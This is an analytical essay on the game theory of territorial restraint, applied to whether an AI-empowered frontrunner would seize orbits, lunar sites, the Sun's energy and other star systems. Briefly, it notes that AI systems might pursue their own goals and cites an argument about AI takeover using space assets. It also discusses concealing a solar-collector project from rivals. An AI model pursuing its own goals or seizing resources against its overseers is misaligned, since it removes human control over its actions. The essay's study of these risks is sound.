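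| | Assurance game: B holds back | Assurance game: B claims | Prisoner's dilemma: B holds back | Prisoner's dilemma: B claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A claims** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The games differ only in whether a power prefers mutual restraint or being the only one to claim. In both, a power that expects the other to claim should claim too, since its payoff is then 1 rather than 0.

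In the assurance game with these payoffs, a power should hold back if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Two powers that both want restraint can still make claims if each doubts that the other will hold back. Inspections, public promises and regular meetings can therefore build enough trust for both to hold back, even if no one enforces anything.

Trust doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because even a power that is certain its rival will hold back does best by making a claim. An agreement has to change the payoffs, for example by punishing a claim or by giving each side a better share of what they use together.

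In the model, rich land can create either an assurance game or the temptation of a prisoner's dilemma. If q is 0.05 with a restrained rival and 0.8 with an aggressive one, it is an assurance game, because holding back is better against the restrained rival and claiming is better against the aggressive one. But this assumes that one power can use the land without leaving less for the other, as with Antarctic weather data. If the two have to split its value, as with offshore oil, each expects only about 853 from mutual restraint, compared with 1,600 from claiming alone, so each is tempted to claim, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

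American policy in 1958 looks like one side of an assurance game, since Washington came to prefer mutual restraint but wanted to have a claim ready. The Soviet side is less clear. If American intelligence was right that Moscow would probably abstain even after an American claim, Washington needed less trust than an assurance game requires.

Firms can also do best when they all wait. *Strategic investment under uncertainty*, a survey of investment models, describes two identical firms that both wait at first, then both invest if the market improves. If they had both invested at the start, each would have been worse off.

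### Racing for the prize

A table that shows a single decision leaves out timing. A power can claim this year, next year or in twenty years, and its rival can try to claim just before it does.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, studied this problem with two firms deciding when to adopt a new technology that gets cheaper over time. Both firms would like to wait for the cost to fall. But the first to adopt earns a monopoly profit for a while, because the second has less to gain and puts off adopting. Each firm therefore wants to adopt slightly before the other.

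Suppose land is worth 100 to whoever claims it first and nothing to anyone else. Claiming and holding it costs 150 today, and the cost falls by 10 a year until it reaches 20 in year 13. Ignoring interest, a power with no rival would wait until year 13 and gain 80. A rival, if there is one, could claim in year 12 and gain 70. The first power could then plan to claim in year 11 and gain 60. The two would keep moving the date earlier until year 5, when claiming costs 100 and whoever gets the land spends its entire value to get it.

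In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, too, the leader ends up no better off than the follower. Smirnov and Wait (2013), in *Innovation in a generalized timing game*, describe the leader as entering too early and so losing all the gains from leading. Fudenberg and Tirole found that this equality holds for two firms but does not generally hold for more, so a race among several powers need not leave them equally well off, though it could still be wasteful.

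Racing also undermines the earlier models' case for waiting. Grenadier (2002) found that competition drastically reduces the value of the option to wait, and Mason and Weeds (2003) found that the threat of pre-emption can eliminate it. A power might claim land it knows almost nothing about because it expects a rival to take the land before it can learn more.

Fudenberg and Tirole also showed that firms can avoid a race if the gain from going first is small enough. Both can then wait and adopt late, because neither has a reason to jump ahead. Where several outcomes are stable, they thought firms would settle on the one that was best for both. The gain from claiming Antarctica first was probably small enough, because both superpowers could already use the land.

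*Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (Steg, 2015) divides Fudenberg and Tirole's timeline into phases. At first both firms are better off waiting, and each would rather follow than lead. Later, going first becomes an advantage, and the firms may start trying to pre-empt each other. If the firms foresee this later phase, the best time to agree not to race is before it begins. The two superpowers did this when they gave up any claim to the Moon before either could land anyone there.

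### When only one side can claim

The tables above assume that both sides can claim the land. If A is so far ahead that B cannot claim at all, only the columns where B holds back remain, and A can choose the outcome it prefers without worrying about B's intentions. A holds back if it has assurance-game payoffs and claims if it has prisoner's dilemma payoffs.

Research on patent races helps show how large a lead has to be to deter rivals. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that firms compete hard when they are nearly even, but that if one gets far enough ahead, the others drop out. The lead needed depends on whether a firm that is behind can jump ahead. If it can't, and if two firms could not both profit from staying in the race, even a tiny head start makes the follower give up. If the follower might make a breakthrough, or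 if the leader sees the follower's progress only after a delay, the race can go on. A power with a modest lead and a clear view of its rivals may therefore be safer than one with a large lead and a poor view of them.

In the model of a claim, a completely secure lead means that q is zero. If the rival cannot fight over the claim either, s and t are also zero. Waiting is then better as long as a claim costs more than a continued presence. With the earlier numbers, the rich land is worth 1,798 to a power that waits and 1,790 to one that claims. The leader has no reason to hurry, but it also has very little reason not to claim, because the risk of conflict, which made up more than half of the extra cost of claiming, is gone.

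Whether the leader holds back depends heavily on how long it expects to stay ahead. A 1 in 225 chance that a rival will catch up and take the rich land is enough to erase the small advantage of waiting. For the poor land, the chance would have to be 40 percent. A leader that expects to lose its lead has a strong reason to claim valuable land while nobody can object.

That reason holds only if the claim will outlast the lead. If a rival that catches up ignores the claim, as the Soviet Union ignored Australia's in Antarctica, the leader loses the land either way. In the model, s rises towards q, and the gain from claiming early shrinks to zero. To benefit from claiming early, a leader would have to build something that later arrivals couldn't ignore or remove, or use up the resources before they came. Much of the question about resources in space depends on which of these is possible.

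Other governments can also punish a claim by using areas of policy where they are not behind. They might respond to a claim on remote land with tariffs, or by closing their ports to the leader's ships. In the model, this keeps t and K above zero even when the rival cannot reach the land. But the land in the second case is worth so much that only a very damaging response would make a difference. With K at 20 and a 50 percent chance of conflict, even a 1 percent risk of losing the land would justify a claim.

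### Politics, prestige and principle

In the model, a government is one person comparing gains and losses. Real leaders also have to stay in power, so they may weigh a claim differently from the country as a whole. Restraint may lose them support at home. Resentment at the lack of an American claim, for example, lost the Antarctic Treaty votes in the Senate. Domestic politics can also favor restraint, if voters object to the expense of holding distant land.

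Prestige could be added to the model as a benefit of claiming. A claim to the poor land would then be worth making if it brought more than 14 in prestige, even though the land would probably turn out to be worthless. But conspicuous restraint can also bring prestige, as Khrushchev seems to have hoped when he disclaimed the Moon. And prestige can keep a race going after territory is no longer at stake, as it did between the two superpowers after the Outer Space Treaty.

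Moral motives are harder to include in the model. In the model, a loss to other countries matters only if they can respond, so a power with helpless rivals has no reason to consider their losses. A government that thought it wrong to take common land would hold back even from the rich land with no treaty. In Antarctica, where a claim would have been more trouble than it was worth, both a principled government and a merely prudent one would hold back. Their behavior would differ only where taking the land was easy and nobody could resist.

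## What could an AI frontrunner take in space?

When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to claim the Moon, neither could have done much with it. An AI frontrunner, whether a state, a company or a coalition, might be able to do much more. Advanced AI could speed up research on rockets and robots. Robots that build more robots could then make industry grow much faster than it ever has, first on Earth and later in space.

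### From faster research to faster industry

MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that human research effort grows about 4 percent a year. The number of AI systems that companies could run at a given level of ability was growing about 25-fold a year, because computing power for running them grew 2.5-fold and each unit of it could run ten times as many systems as a year earlier. The paper argues that once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would start to grow at a rate closer to that of AI.

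Extra researchers help less and less, because the easy discoveries come first and people working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both, they estimate that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over a decade to produce a century's worth of technological progress. In their conservative scenario, it grows ten-million-fold. Experiments and drug trials would still take time, but they think a century's progress in a decade is more likely than not.

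Industry has always needed human workers, so adding machines without adding people eventually brings little extra output. If AI and dexterous robots could do almost all human work, factories could make the robots, power plants and chips for more factories, and output could keep doubling. *The industrial explosion* estimates that AI that only directed human workers could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, and that fully automated industry could then copy itself about once a year with today's physical technology.

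Most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth this much, as Tom Davidson acknowledges in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which takes the possibility seriously. Even if AI does brilliant research, shortages of land, energy and machinery may slow growth, and governments may restrict how people use AI.

Robots are still scarce. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* puts the average doubling time of robot production at about three years. That is fast compared with the world economy, though small industries often grow quickly and then slow down. The supply of precision gearboxes would currently limit production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times present output. Epoch AI expects that limit to rise, but new factories take time to build.

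### Outgrowing everyone else

Davidson asks whether the leading country could end up with nearly all the world's output without attacking anyone. Two countries that both grow at 3 percent a year keep the same relative size forever. But if a country can spend its output on more AI and robots, which produce more output, the bigger economy may grow faster. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

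Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k sets how strongly size feeds growth. Suppose that country A starts with an output of 2, country B with 1, and k is 0.02. At first A grows at 4 percent a year and B at 2 percent. After 20 years A's economy is 6 times as big as B's, and after 24 years it is 26 times as big. In year 25 the equation gives A infinite output, so real growth would have to slow before then, but by that time B might be far behind.

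Trade weakens this argument because countries that trade grow together. A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow all the others combined, and the United States has about a quarter. Davidson notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 percent.

He finds copying a more serious objection. Followers can copy a technology for less than the leader spent inventing it. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a great deal by helping foreigners build robots. To prevent this, the US government would have to restrict its own companies.

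Taking resources in space is another way to get ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare it to the expansion of Russia, which grew its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours. Russia is still powerful largely because of that land.

Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take much more than 60 percent of the solar system. But even a proportional share could make a temporary lead permanent. On Earth, other countries would catch up once the leader ran out of new technology to discover. They could not catch up in the same way if the leader already held most of the solar system's resources.

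### Near-Earth positions and lunar sites

The nearest things an AI frontrunner could take are useful orbits, a few places on the Moon and the routes between them. By mid-2025 more than 10,000 satellites were operating in low Earth orbit, according to 80,000 Hours' *Space governance*. The cost of launching a kilogram has fallen from about $50,000 on the Space Shuttle to less than $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, and SpaceX is aiming for about $10.

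Some analysts think a power could control this region by holding a few key positions. The Earth and Moon have five Lagrange points, where the balance of forces lets a spacecraft keep its place with little fuel. The space news site Copernical reports that the few efficient routes to the Moon have been compared to the Strait of Hormuz. The comparison is loose, because a spacecraft can take a slower or more expensive route, and the useful region around a Lagrange point is thousands of kilometres wide.

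The first power to reach the Moon could gain a more lasting advantage by building infrastructure there, such as a mass driver, an electric track that throws cargo off the Moon without a rocket. AFPC's *Strategic Implications of Lunar Mass Drivers as a Dual-Use Technology* (2026) warns that a competitor who built one first could control logistics and influence access to key regions. Others could build their own, but until then they would pay more to move heavy cargo. Low orbits are harder to hold, because satellites wear out and their owner has to keep replacing them.

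A frontrunner might also try to stop its rivals from leaving Earth. About 80 countries have operated satellites, but fewer than 15 can launch them, according to Geopolitical Futures' *Chokepoints in Space Power*. Project Ploughshares' *Freedom in outer space at risk* warns that a state able to shoot down launches could decide who reaches space.

Doing this from orbit would take many interceptors, because they circle the Earth and only a few are near any launch site at a given moment. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026), on missile defence, explains that the number depends partly on how fast the interceptors fly, how quickly the defender decides to fire, how long the target's engines burn and how many missiles leave at once. Rockets bound for orbit should be easier targets than missiles, since they usually burn for longer and leave from known sites.

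Filling orbits with debris looks less promising. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) examined whether debris could block all launches. In the discussion under *Could space debris block access to outer space?*, its author concluded that deliberately creating debris mattered much less than it had first seemed, and that other ways of blocking launches might work much better.

Weaker powers can disrupt space too. CSIS's *Can Space Be Disrupted Like the Strait of Hormuz?* concludes from Hormuz that a country can keep up a disruption without being the stronger side. If a frontrunner blocked its rivals' launches, they could attack its own rockets, which also have to leave from Earth. Blocking launches would therefore suit a frontrunner best once its industry in space no longer needed supplies from Earth.

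### The Sun's energy

The Sun's energy is a far bigger prize. People use about 0.01 percent as much energy as Earth receives in sunlight, and Earth receives about one part in two billion of what the Sun gives off. The Sun's whole output is therefore roughly 20 trillion times present human energy use. Energy use would have to double about 44 times to reach that level, which would take about 44 years if it doubled every year and about 1,000 years if it grew 3 percent a year.

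To collect this energy, an AI frontrunner could build a Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg described a way to build one by taking Mercury apart. In their plan, the mining takes 31 years, but 99 percent of the material comes out in the last four because each batch of collectors powers the mining for a larger batch.

With exponential growth, the value of a head start depends on how many times the leader's collectors double during it. Suppose two powers start with collectors of the same total size, double them at the same rate and keep whatever they build until all the sunlight is taken. If the leader is n doublings ahead, its final share of the sunlight is 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ + 1).

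| Leader's head start | Industry doubles every 3 years | Every year | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 53% | 59% | 98% |
| 2 years | 61% | 80% | Almost 100% |
| 5 years | 76% | 97% | Almost 100% |

How much an AI frontrunner could take in space depends on how fast automated industry would grow there. A six-month lead would make little difference if industry doubled every three years, but it would let the frontrunner take almost everything if industry doubled every month. MacAskill and Moorhouse think, though they are not sure, that doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, since some living things already multiply that fast.

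The table also assumes that each power keeps what it builds, which may be false. A latecomer could put its collectors closer to the Sun and shade the leader's. The leader could respond by moving its own collectors closer still, up to the point where they would overheat. It might also use its larger energy supply to attack the latecomer.

Rivals might not notice the project in time to respond. Thin collectors turned edge-on to Earth would be very hard to see, and a company could say they were only there to power an asteroid mine. It probably couldn't hide the project for long, but a few years could be enough if industry was doubling quickly.

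The Outer Space Treaty sets no limit on how many solar collectors a country may put in orbit around the Sun. A frontrunner could therefore take most of the Sun's energy without claiming territory, just as it could take the ice in a lunar crater.

### Other star systems

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that about 10 billion galaxies are within reach, each with around 100 billion stars. The first spacecraft could carry machines instead of people, and the machines could build what they need from local material and send out more spacecraft. The minimum energy needed to accelerate 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99 percent of the speed of light is less than the Sun gives off in a minute.

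Stopping a probe is harder than launching it. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) gives a formula for the mass a probe needs to slow down at its destination. At 99 percent of the speed of light, a one-kilogram payload needs a probe of about 14 kilograms if its rocket converts all its fuel into light, and about 4.5 billion kilograms if it uses a fusion rocket. At half the speed of light, the fusion rocket needs about 100 kilograms, so the first settlers might have to travel more slowly than the energy figure suggests.

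A probe that left later could arrive first if it travelled faster. A probe travelling at half the speed of light takes 2,000 years to reach a star 1,000 light years away. One that leaves a century later at 60 percent of the speed of light arrives more than 230 years before the first. Sandberg concludes that rival groups might rationally wait until their technology stopped improving.

After that, the group with more resources would win, because it could send an equally heavy but faster probe to every target its rival chose. The poorer group could concentrate on a few targets, but a richer group that knew the plan could do the same. The poorer group's best chance might be to launch early and in secret. Since the Sun is by far the largest source of energy nearby, whoever controlled most of its output would have a great advantage in the race for other stars.

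Arriving first may also bring more lasting control in other star systems than near Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that star systems would be easier to defend than to attack. An attacker many light years away has only old information about the defences, while the defender has a whole star's energy close at hand. Sandberg assumes that nobody would take a settled system by force, partly because the defenders could destroy its resources rather than surrender them. Both judgments are guesses, because nobody has fought such a war and the technology doesn't exist.

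### Burning the cosmic commons

If many independent groups settled the stars, competition could use up much of what made the stars worth settling. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models colonists who send out "seeds", spacecraft that start new colonies at "oases" such as stars. Each colony grows for a while and then launches its own seeds. Nobody enforces property rights over empty oases, so the first seed to land gets the oasis. Colonies have different values, and each chooses how long to stay and how fast to travel.

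The number of seeds that a colony can expect to deliver to the next oases is

G = R / (C × A)

where R is the resources it has built up, C is the cost of each seed and A is how many it must launch for one to survive the journey. Leaving sooner reduces R, and flying faster raises C or A.

Suppose a colony at the frontier can deliver 100 seeds. Another colony leaves earlier and flies faster but delivers only five. Its descendants reach the next oases first, so they soon hold the frontier, until a still faster group overtakes them. This continues until G, the average number of a colony's seeds that survive to start new colonies, falls to one. Any group that went faster still would die out. At that point, each colony grows enormously and launches a vast number of seeds, but on average only one survives.

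Colonists at the frontier would use up whatever supported fast growth and leave the rest behind. This would happen even if no colonist wanted it, because those who stayed to build something lasting would no longer be at the frontier. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves most of the slow-burning trunks.

Reaching high speeds would use up much of a group's mass, even without many generations of competition. In Sandberg's calculations, a group that put everything it had into the race would turn part of its mass into energy to launch the rest. It would have to convert half its mass to reach 87 percent of light speed, and 86 percent of its mass to reach 99 percent of light speed.

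Hanson's result depends on a long process with many generations. Sandberg's probes could travel straight from one solar system to distant galaxies, which would leave far fewer generations for competition to select the fastest. Colonists could also race first and use the remaining resources for something else later, if they still wanted to. Hanson notes that he left out possible coordination between colonies and slower waves of colonists with different preferences.

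Hanson (2008) later argued in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period. A single frontrunner that controlled every launch could prevent the race and its waste by taking everything itself, though perhaps only until its distant colonies began to make their own decisions.

### Could growth on Earth settle the contest first?

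One country might win the contest for space before anyone had built much there. Earth receives about 10,000 times as much energy from the Sun as people use, so energy use could double about 13 times before matching it, though waste heat would become a serious problem sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fusion plants producing half as much power as the sunlight reaching Earth would warm the planet by tens of degrees. Even so, an economy whose energy use doubled every year could grow on Earth for about a decade, and in that time one country might get far enough ahead to dictate what the others did in space.

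Satellites alone would probably not bring that kind of power. *AI takeover using space assets* makes this argument about a superintelligent AI, on the grounds that equipment in space is vulnerable, while infrastructure and armed forces on the ground have backups and can adapt. In Hanson's model, too, colonists generally do better by staying in their home system until growth there slows.

But a country that was behind on Earth might put a much larger share of its resources into space and start the doublings there first. Heat and land would also eventually limit the leader's growth on Earth. Growth on Earth may well decide which country can take the Sun's energy, but that country would still have to take it to keep its lead for good.

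### Who might be ahead?

The most obvious candidates for AI frontrunner are the United States and China, because they have leading AI companies, large industries and armed forces. A coalition is also possible. Davidson notes that the United States and its allies produce more than half of world output and already restrict exports of AI chips.

A company would find it harder than a country to overtake the rest of the world. In Davidson's example, a company acquires $1 trillion of factories and equipment and has nine months to overtake everyone else, who together have about $400 trillion, so it would have to double its stock every month. Davidson originally expected doubling to take about a year and thought the company would probably fail. He later thought its chances were better because AI might improve greatly before the industrial race began. A company can coordinate its work more easily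 than a country, but its government would have strong reasons to stop it.

However, governments don't always restrain such companies. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026) compares SpaceX, which dominates the world launch market, to the chartered companies that empires once used to expand overseas. It argues that competition between countries gives governments a reason to support their national champions. Elon Musk already controls both SpaceX and an AI developer.

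AI systems might do most of the work for any of these frontrunners. That could let a small group act without the cooperation of many officials, soldiers or engineers. The systems might also pursue their own goals, in which case the frontrunner would not really be deciding what to take.

In late 2026 the known leads in AI are short. The best downloadable Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, though companies also have stronger unreleased models. Davidson points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying American training methods. In the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, a commenter replied that secrets would leak less once AI systems did the research, because no human employees would know them. The commenter thought a head start of years, and perhaps even months, could then be enough.

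The leader in AI may not lead in space. According to a workshop summary from the Center for Global Security Research (2025), it was increasingly likely that China would reach the Moon by 2030 and that the United States would not.

Industry beyond Earth has hardly begun, and nobody has built a factory on the Moon or an asteroid. Start-ups such as AstroForge and Karman+ have raised tens of millions of dollars to mine asteroids, but Japan's Hayabusa2 mission brought back only about 5 grams of asteroid material, and the American OSIRIS-REx mission about 122 grams. A frontrunner would have to develop machines that can mine, refine and build in space before its industry there could start doubling, and it could lose a lead of a few months while doing so.

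## Would an AI frontrunner have the same reasons to hold back?

An AI frontrunner would at first share several of the Cold War powers' reasons for restraint, but most of these would weaken as its space industry and its lead grew. It would also have some reasons that Eisenhower and Khrushchev lacked, because nobody in their day could have taken the Sun's energy or sent machines to other galaxies.

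### The six reasons, one at a time

Nobody could tell Eisenhower what Antarctica was worth, so low or unknown value (1) was a good reason to wait. A frontrunner would have less doubt about the value of space. Astronomers have measured the Sun's output, and a power that already ran automated factories would know roughly what more energy was worth to it. It might not know what a particular asteroid or lunar crater contained until somebody had mined it, but that uncertainty is a reason to prospect before building a mine and hardly a reason to hold back from collecting solar energy.

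The cost of holding territory (2) would matter most at the beginning. Antarctic stations depended on supply ships, but machines that could mine and build on the spot would need little from Earth after the first shipments. The remaining expense would be defence. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* says that if other star systems are easy to defend, a "finders keepers" rule could let the first settlers hold them indefinitely. Positions closer to Earth would be harder to hold.

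Whether a rival in place (3) would restrain the frontrunner depends on the size of the frontrunner's lead. In 1958 Dulles saw no way to remove the Soviets from Antarctica without force, but few rivals are in place in space yet. Barentine and Venkatesan report that the United States made more than half of all launches to low Earth orbit in 2025 and operates most working satellites. According to a November 2026 episode of Forethought's podcast *ForeWord*, the American share of world launch capacity could reach around 99 percent once SpaceX's Starship rocket is flying.

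A frontrunner with that kind of lead would get to most places first, and would then have to decide whether to keep others from following. Rivals it tried to keep out could fight back by jamming or hacking its spacecraft, firing lasers from the ground or attacking its launch sites. A rival that had already built even a small industry in space, one that could grow without supplies from Earth, would be in much the same position as the Soviets at Mirny, because removing it would probably mean a war.

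Counterclaims (4) would take a different form. The conflicting claims that Dulles feared would have been made on paper, but a paper claim would not stop a rival's machines, so a power could usefully answer a grab only by making its own. If the second power were only a few months behind, it could do this, and the two might then waste much of what they were racing for. The frontrunner would have little to fear from the claims of a power many doublings behind, because that power could not back them with a grab of its own.

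Access without ownership (5) was the main reason the superpowers did not take territory, and it would probably last for a while in space. A swarm of collectors that caught a thousandth of the Sun's light would leave 99.9 percent of it for everyone else. After ten more doublings, however, the swarm would catch all of it, and that would take only a decade if the swarm doubled every year. Freedom to use space would therefore be enough to keep the peace among early miners, but the powers would later have to agree on shares, as countries do with a fishery.

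Standing with others (6) would matter for as long as the frontrunner needed something from them. William MacAskill points out in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control essential parts of the chip supply chain. Chip factories take a long time to build, so these countries would have a lot of bargaining power early in an AI boom. If the frontrunner were a coalition, it would also have to keep its own members content. Both restraints would end once the frontrunner could make everything it needed at home.

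Nuclear weapons might not take their place. Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance, doubts that a superpower left behind on Earth could convincingly threaten mutual destruction to get access to half the galaxy. He adds that leaders who wanted to stay in power would not make such a threat. He is probably right about the galaxy, which would do little for anyone alive when the threat was made. But a threat over the Sun's energy might be easier to believe, because a country that lost its share could be at its rival's mercy within a few years.

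### What a year of waiting costs

As the universe expands, some galaxies move permanently out of reach every year. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, estimates that the yearly loss is only about one part in five billion of what humanity could reach. If about 10 billion galaxies are reachable now, that is about two galaxies a year. A century of delay would put about one part in 50 million out of reach.

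Pablo and Leo, two editors of an online encyclopedia entry on the subject, record an even lower estimate. The universe has existed for roughly 10 billion years, so its value should decay by no more than about one part in 10 billion a year, and observations seem to fit that. Similarly, the Sun has about five billion years of its present life left, so a year of unused sunlight is about one part in five billion of what remains.

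In absolute terms the loss is enormous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it "astronomical waste" in 2003. He estimated that each second of delay in settling the stars loses more than ten trillion possible lives, counting only the stars in our local supercluster of galaxies and assuming that each could support 10 billion people. He still concluded that avoiding catastrophe matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades, but a catastrophe that prevented settlement altogether would lose everything. He calculated that reducing the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. With Ord's figure, it would be worth about 50 million years.

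Bostrom's conclusion depends on counting the lives of people who do not exist yet. Someone who cared only about people alive today would have more reason to hurry, because those people might die before the benefits arrived. That is a reason to develop medicine and industry quickly, and perhaps to use some of the solar system's resources early, but it is no reason to rush to galaxies millions of light years away.

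The small loss from delay is a good reason for everyone to wait together, but a much weaker reason for a frontrunner to wait alone. Even a one in a thousand chance each year that a rival would take everything first would be a risk five million times as large as the yearly loss from the expansion of the universe. A frontrunner would be hurrying because of its rivals, so an agreement that also restrained them would remove most of the risk of waiting.

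### Time to decide what the resources are for

Eisenhower wanted to know what he would do with a horse before he bought it. The hardest part of deciding what to do with the resources of space is moral. People disagree about which lives are worth living, whether digital minds can suffer, and whether more happy people make the world better. Ord has recommended a "long reflection", a period in which humanity works through such questions before it spreads to the stars. MacAskill has similarly argued that humanity should first reach a secure position and decide later what future to aim for.

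This is option value again, but the new information would be about ethics instead of minerals, and settling other stars might be irreversible. The career advice organization 80,000 Hours warns that if groups rushed to settle beyond Earth, they would find it much harder to agree afterwards to a period of reflection or a ban on some terrible weapon. If self-replicating probes left all at once, whoever launched them might lock in the values and governments of most places that people would ever settle.

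In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse add a practical reason to wait. An agreement not to send out settlement probes for a time, or not without wide approval, would let people use superintelligent AI to think about how to govern the stars. An AI frontrunner would be better placed than anyone in history to get that help.

But a frontrunner could agree with all of this and still take the resources first. It could say it was keeping them safe until everyone had worked out what is valuable. On its own, uncertainty about what is valuable gives a frontrunner much less reason to avoid controlling the resources than to avoid using them up or launching probes that cannot be called back.

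The best reply is that control would spoil the reflection. Forethought argues that moral progress often depends on open debate, where people must defend their views against critics. A ruler with no rivals would never have to listen to critics. It might also prefer to entrench its power, and the people most likely to seize that much power are probably not the most likely to give it back. However, a frontrunner that trusted itself would find this argument easy to dismiss, so it may not hold back even if everyone else is persuaded.

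### Why share?

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) suggests that agents with different values may do better on average by compromising than by fighting to take everything. The gains could be very large in space, because groups may want different things. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a case where most people want a pleasant, fairly conventional society, while a smaller group wants as much happiness as possible anywhere in the universe. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, which would give each group nearly everything it wanted.

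Groups could also trade based on other differences in what they want. Some might care especially about our own solar system or habitable planets. Some might want resources soon, while others would be happy to wait, and some might accept the risk that aliens had already settled a distant galaxy. Groups could also share resources. For example, people who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom might agree to create a society of beings who have both.

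Even if everyone wanted the same resources, they might prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that before a race to superintelligence, the United States and China should each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of power and resources to a 20 percent chance of getting everything. How much a leader would concede depends on its values and how confident it is of winning. The table below shows two illustrative cases. In the first, twice the resources are worth twice as much to the leader. In the second, their value grows with the square root of the amount, so four times the resources are worth only twice as much. If the leader has a chance p of winning everything, it will accept any share above p in the first case and above p² in the second.

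| Leader's chance of winning everything | Most it would concede if value grows in proportion | Most it would concede if value grows with the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 80% | 20% | 36% |
| 99% | 1% | 2% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

A leader would concede more to avoid a race or war that destroyed part of the prize. If a tenth would be destroyed, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning, who valued a share of the prize in proportion to its size, would concede up to 28 percent instead of 20. But a leader almost certain of winning would concede almost nothing in either case.

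The method of division also matters, because if governments auctioned star systems, the richest bidder could buy most of them, and a frontrunner might end up with about as much as if it had taken them. Sharing also leaves several powers able to threaten one another. For example, someone who cared deeply about animals could be blackmailed by someone willing to mistreat them. Forethought warns that on many moral views, even a few threats carried out on a large scale could cancel much of the good.

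### Rivals who fear being shut out

A rival that expected the frontrunner to shut it out of space permanently would have a reason to attack while it still could. Interceptors in orbit would strengthen that reason, because if they could shoot down rockets on their way to space, they might also be able to shoot down nuclear missiles. The rival could then lose its nuclear deterrent along with its access to space.

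MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a similar danger with missile defence on Earth. A country that could block its enemies' missiles could strike first without fearing retaliation, so a power that expected to lose its advantage might strike before the defences were ready. They also mention "Thucydides' Trap", the idea that a leading power may start a war to stop a challenger from overtaking it. The frontrunner could therefore be attacked by rivals that were falling behind, and be tempted to attack any that were catching up.

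A credible promise of a share would give both sides less reason to fight. Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher who discussed American launch dominance on the Forethought podcast, expects the United States to build the ability to lock rivals out of space but not use it. That would resemble American policy in 1958, when the government wanted a claim ready but did not announce one. But interceptors would frighten rivals in a way that an unannounced claim did not, because rivals would have to trust every future president not to use them.

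### Values that grow with resources

The case for sharing is weakest if a frontrunner values resources in proportion to their amount. Most people today do not seem to. A second house is worth less to its owner than the first, and an ordinary person would have no use for a galaxy. A leader with similar preferences could give up nearly all of the universe and lose very little that they value.

Forethought gives two reasons to think that proportional values would become more common. People who reflected with the help of superintelligent AI might adopt them. People who became enormously rich, even selfish ones, might also satisfy their easy wants and turn to harder ones. Two groups with proportional values would usually have little to trade, because each would want every star for its own purpose. This could be true even if they disagreed only over small things. Two groups that both valued worship,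 for instance, might want the same resources for different gods.

Such a frontrunner would still have reasons to avoid a destructive war and to wait before launching probes, since both protect the total available. But it would not want to give anything away unless someone could force it to.

### Companies, successors and colonies

A government that held back might not restrain its own companies. Barentine and Venkatesan say the US government is ceding ground to the private firms it has a duty to supervise in space. It is also unclear which private uses of space resources would break the Outer Space Treaty.

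Washington encouraged Lincoln Ellsworth's private claims in Antarctica without saying what they meant for other countries. A modern government could do the same with a company's asteroid mines, but it would find the mines much harder to disown than a claim Ellsworth made by dropping a note from an aircraft.

Later governments may also break their predecessors' promises, or end them legally. Article XVI of the Outer Space Treaty lets a country withdraw on one year's notice. The American Mind's *Space Law for a Space Republic*, which favors leaving the treaty, argues that an American president could do this alone and that the courts would be unlikely to delay it. In *Goldwater v. Carter*, the Supreme Court declined to stop a president from ending a treaty that the Senate had approved. President George W. Bush later left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without objection from Congress or the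 courts.

In the 1960s, a year's notice of withdrawal from the Outer Space Treaty would have given other governments time to protest or prepare. In a fast industrial boom, it might not help them, because the frontrunner could grow too much in the meantime. An industry that doubles every three years grows by about a quarter in a year, while one that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold. A frontrunner might not need to withdraw at all, since the treaty doesn't limit how much sunlight a country may collect.

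Governments of distant colonies would be even harder to hold to an agreement. If a colony broke a promise made on Earth, people in the next galaxy might not find out for millions of years. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) argues that they would then have little reason to spend resources punishing the colony and would rather strengthen their own defences. As cultures diverged across billions of galaxies, some colonies would almost certainly break the rules.

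### Once nobody can object

The hardest problem is that a frontrunner with a secure lead would face no penalty for taking everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that once one side has developed superintelligence, it will no longer have an incentive to share power. The earlier model of a claim gave nearly the same result.

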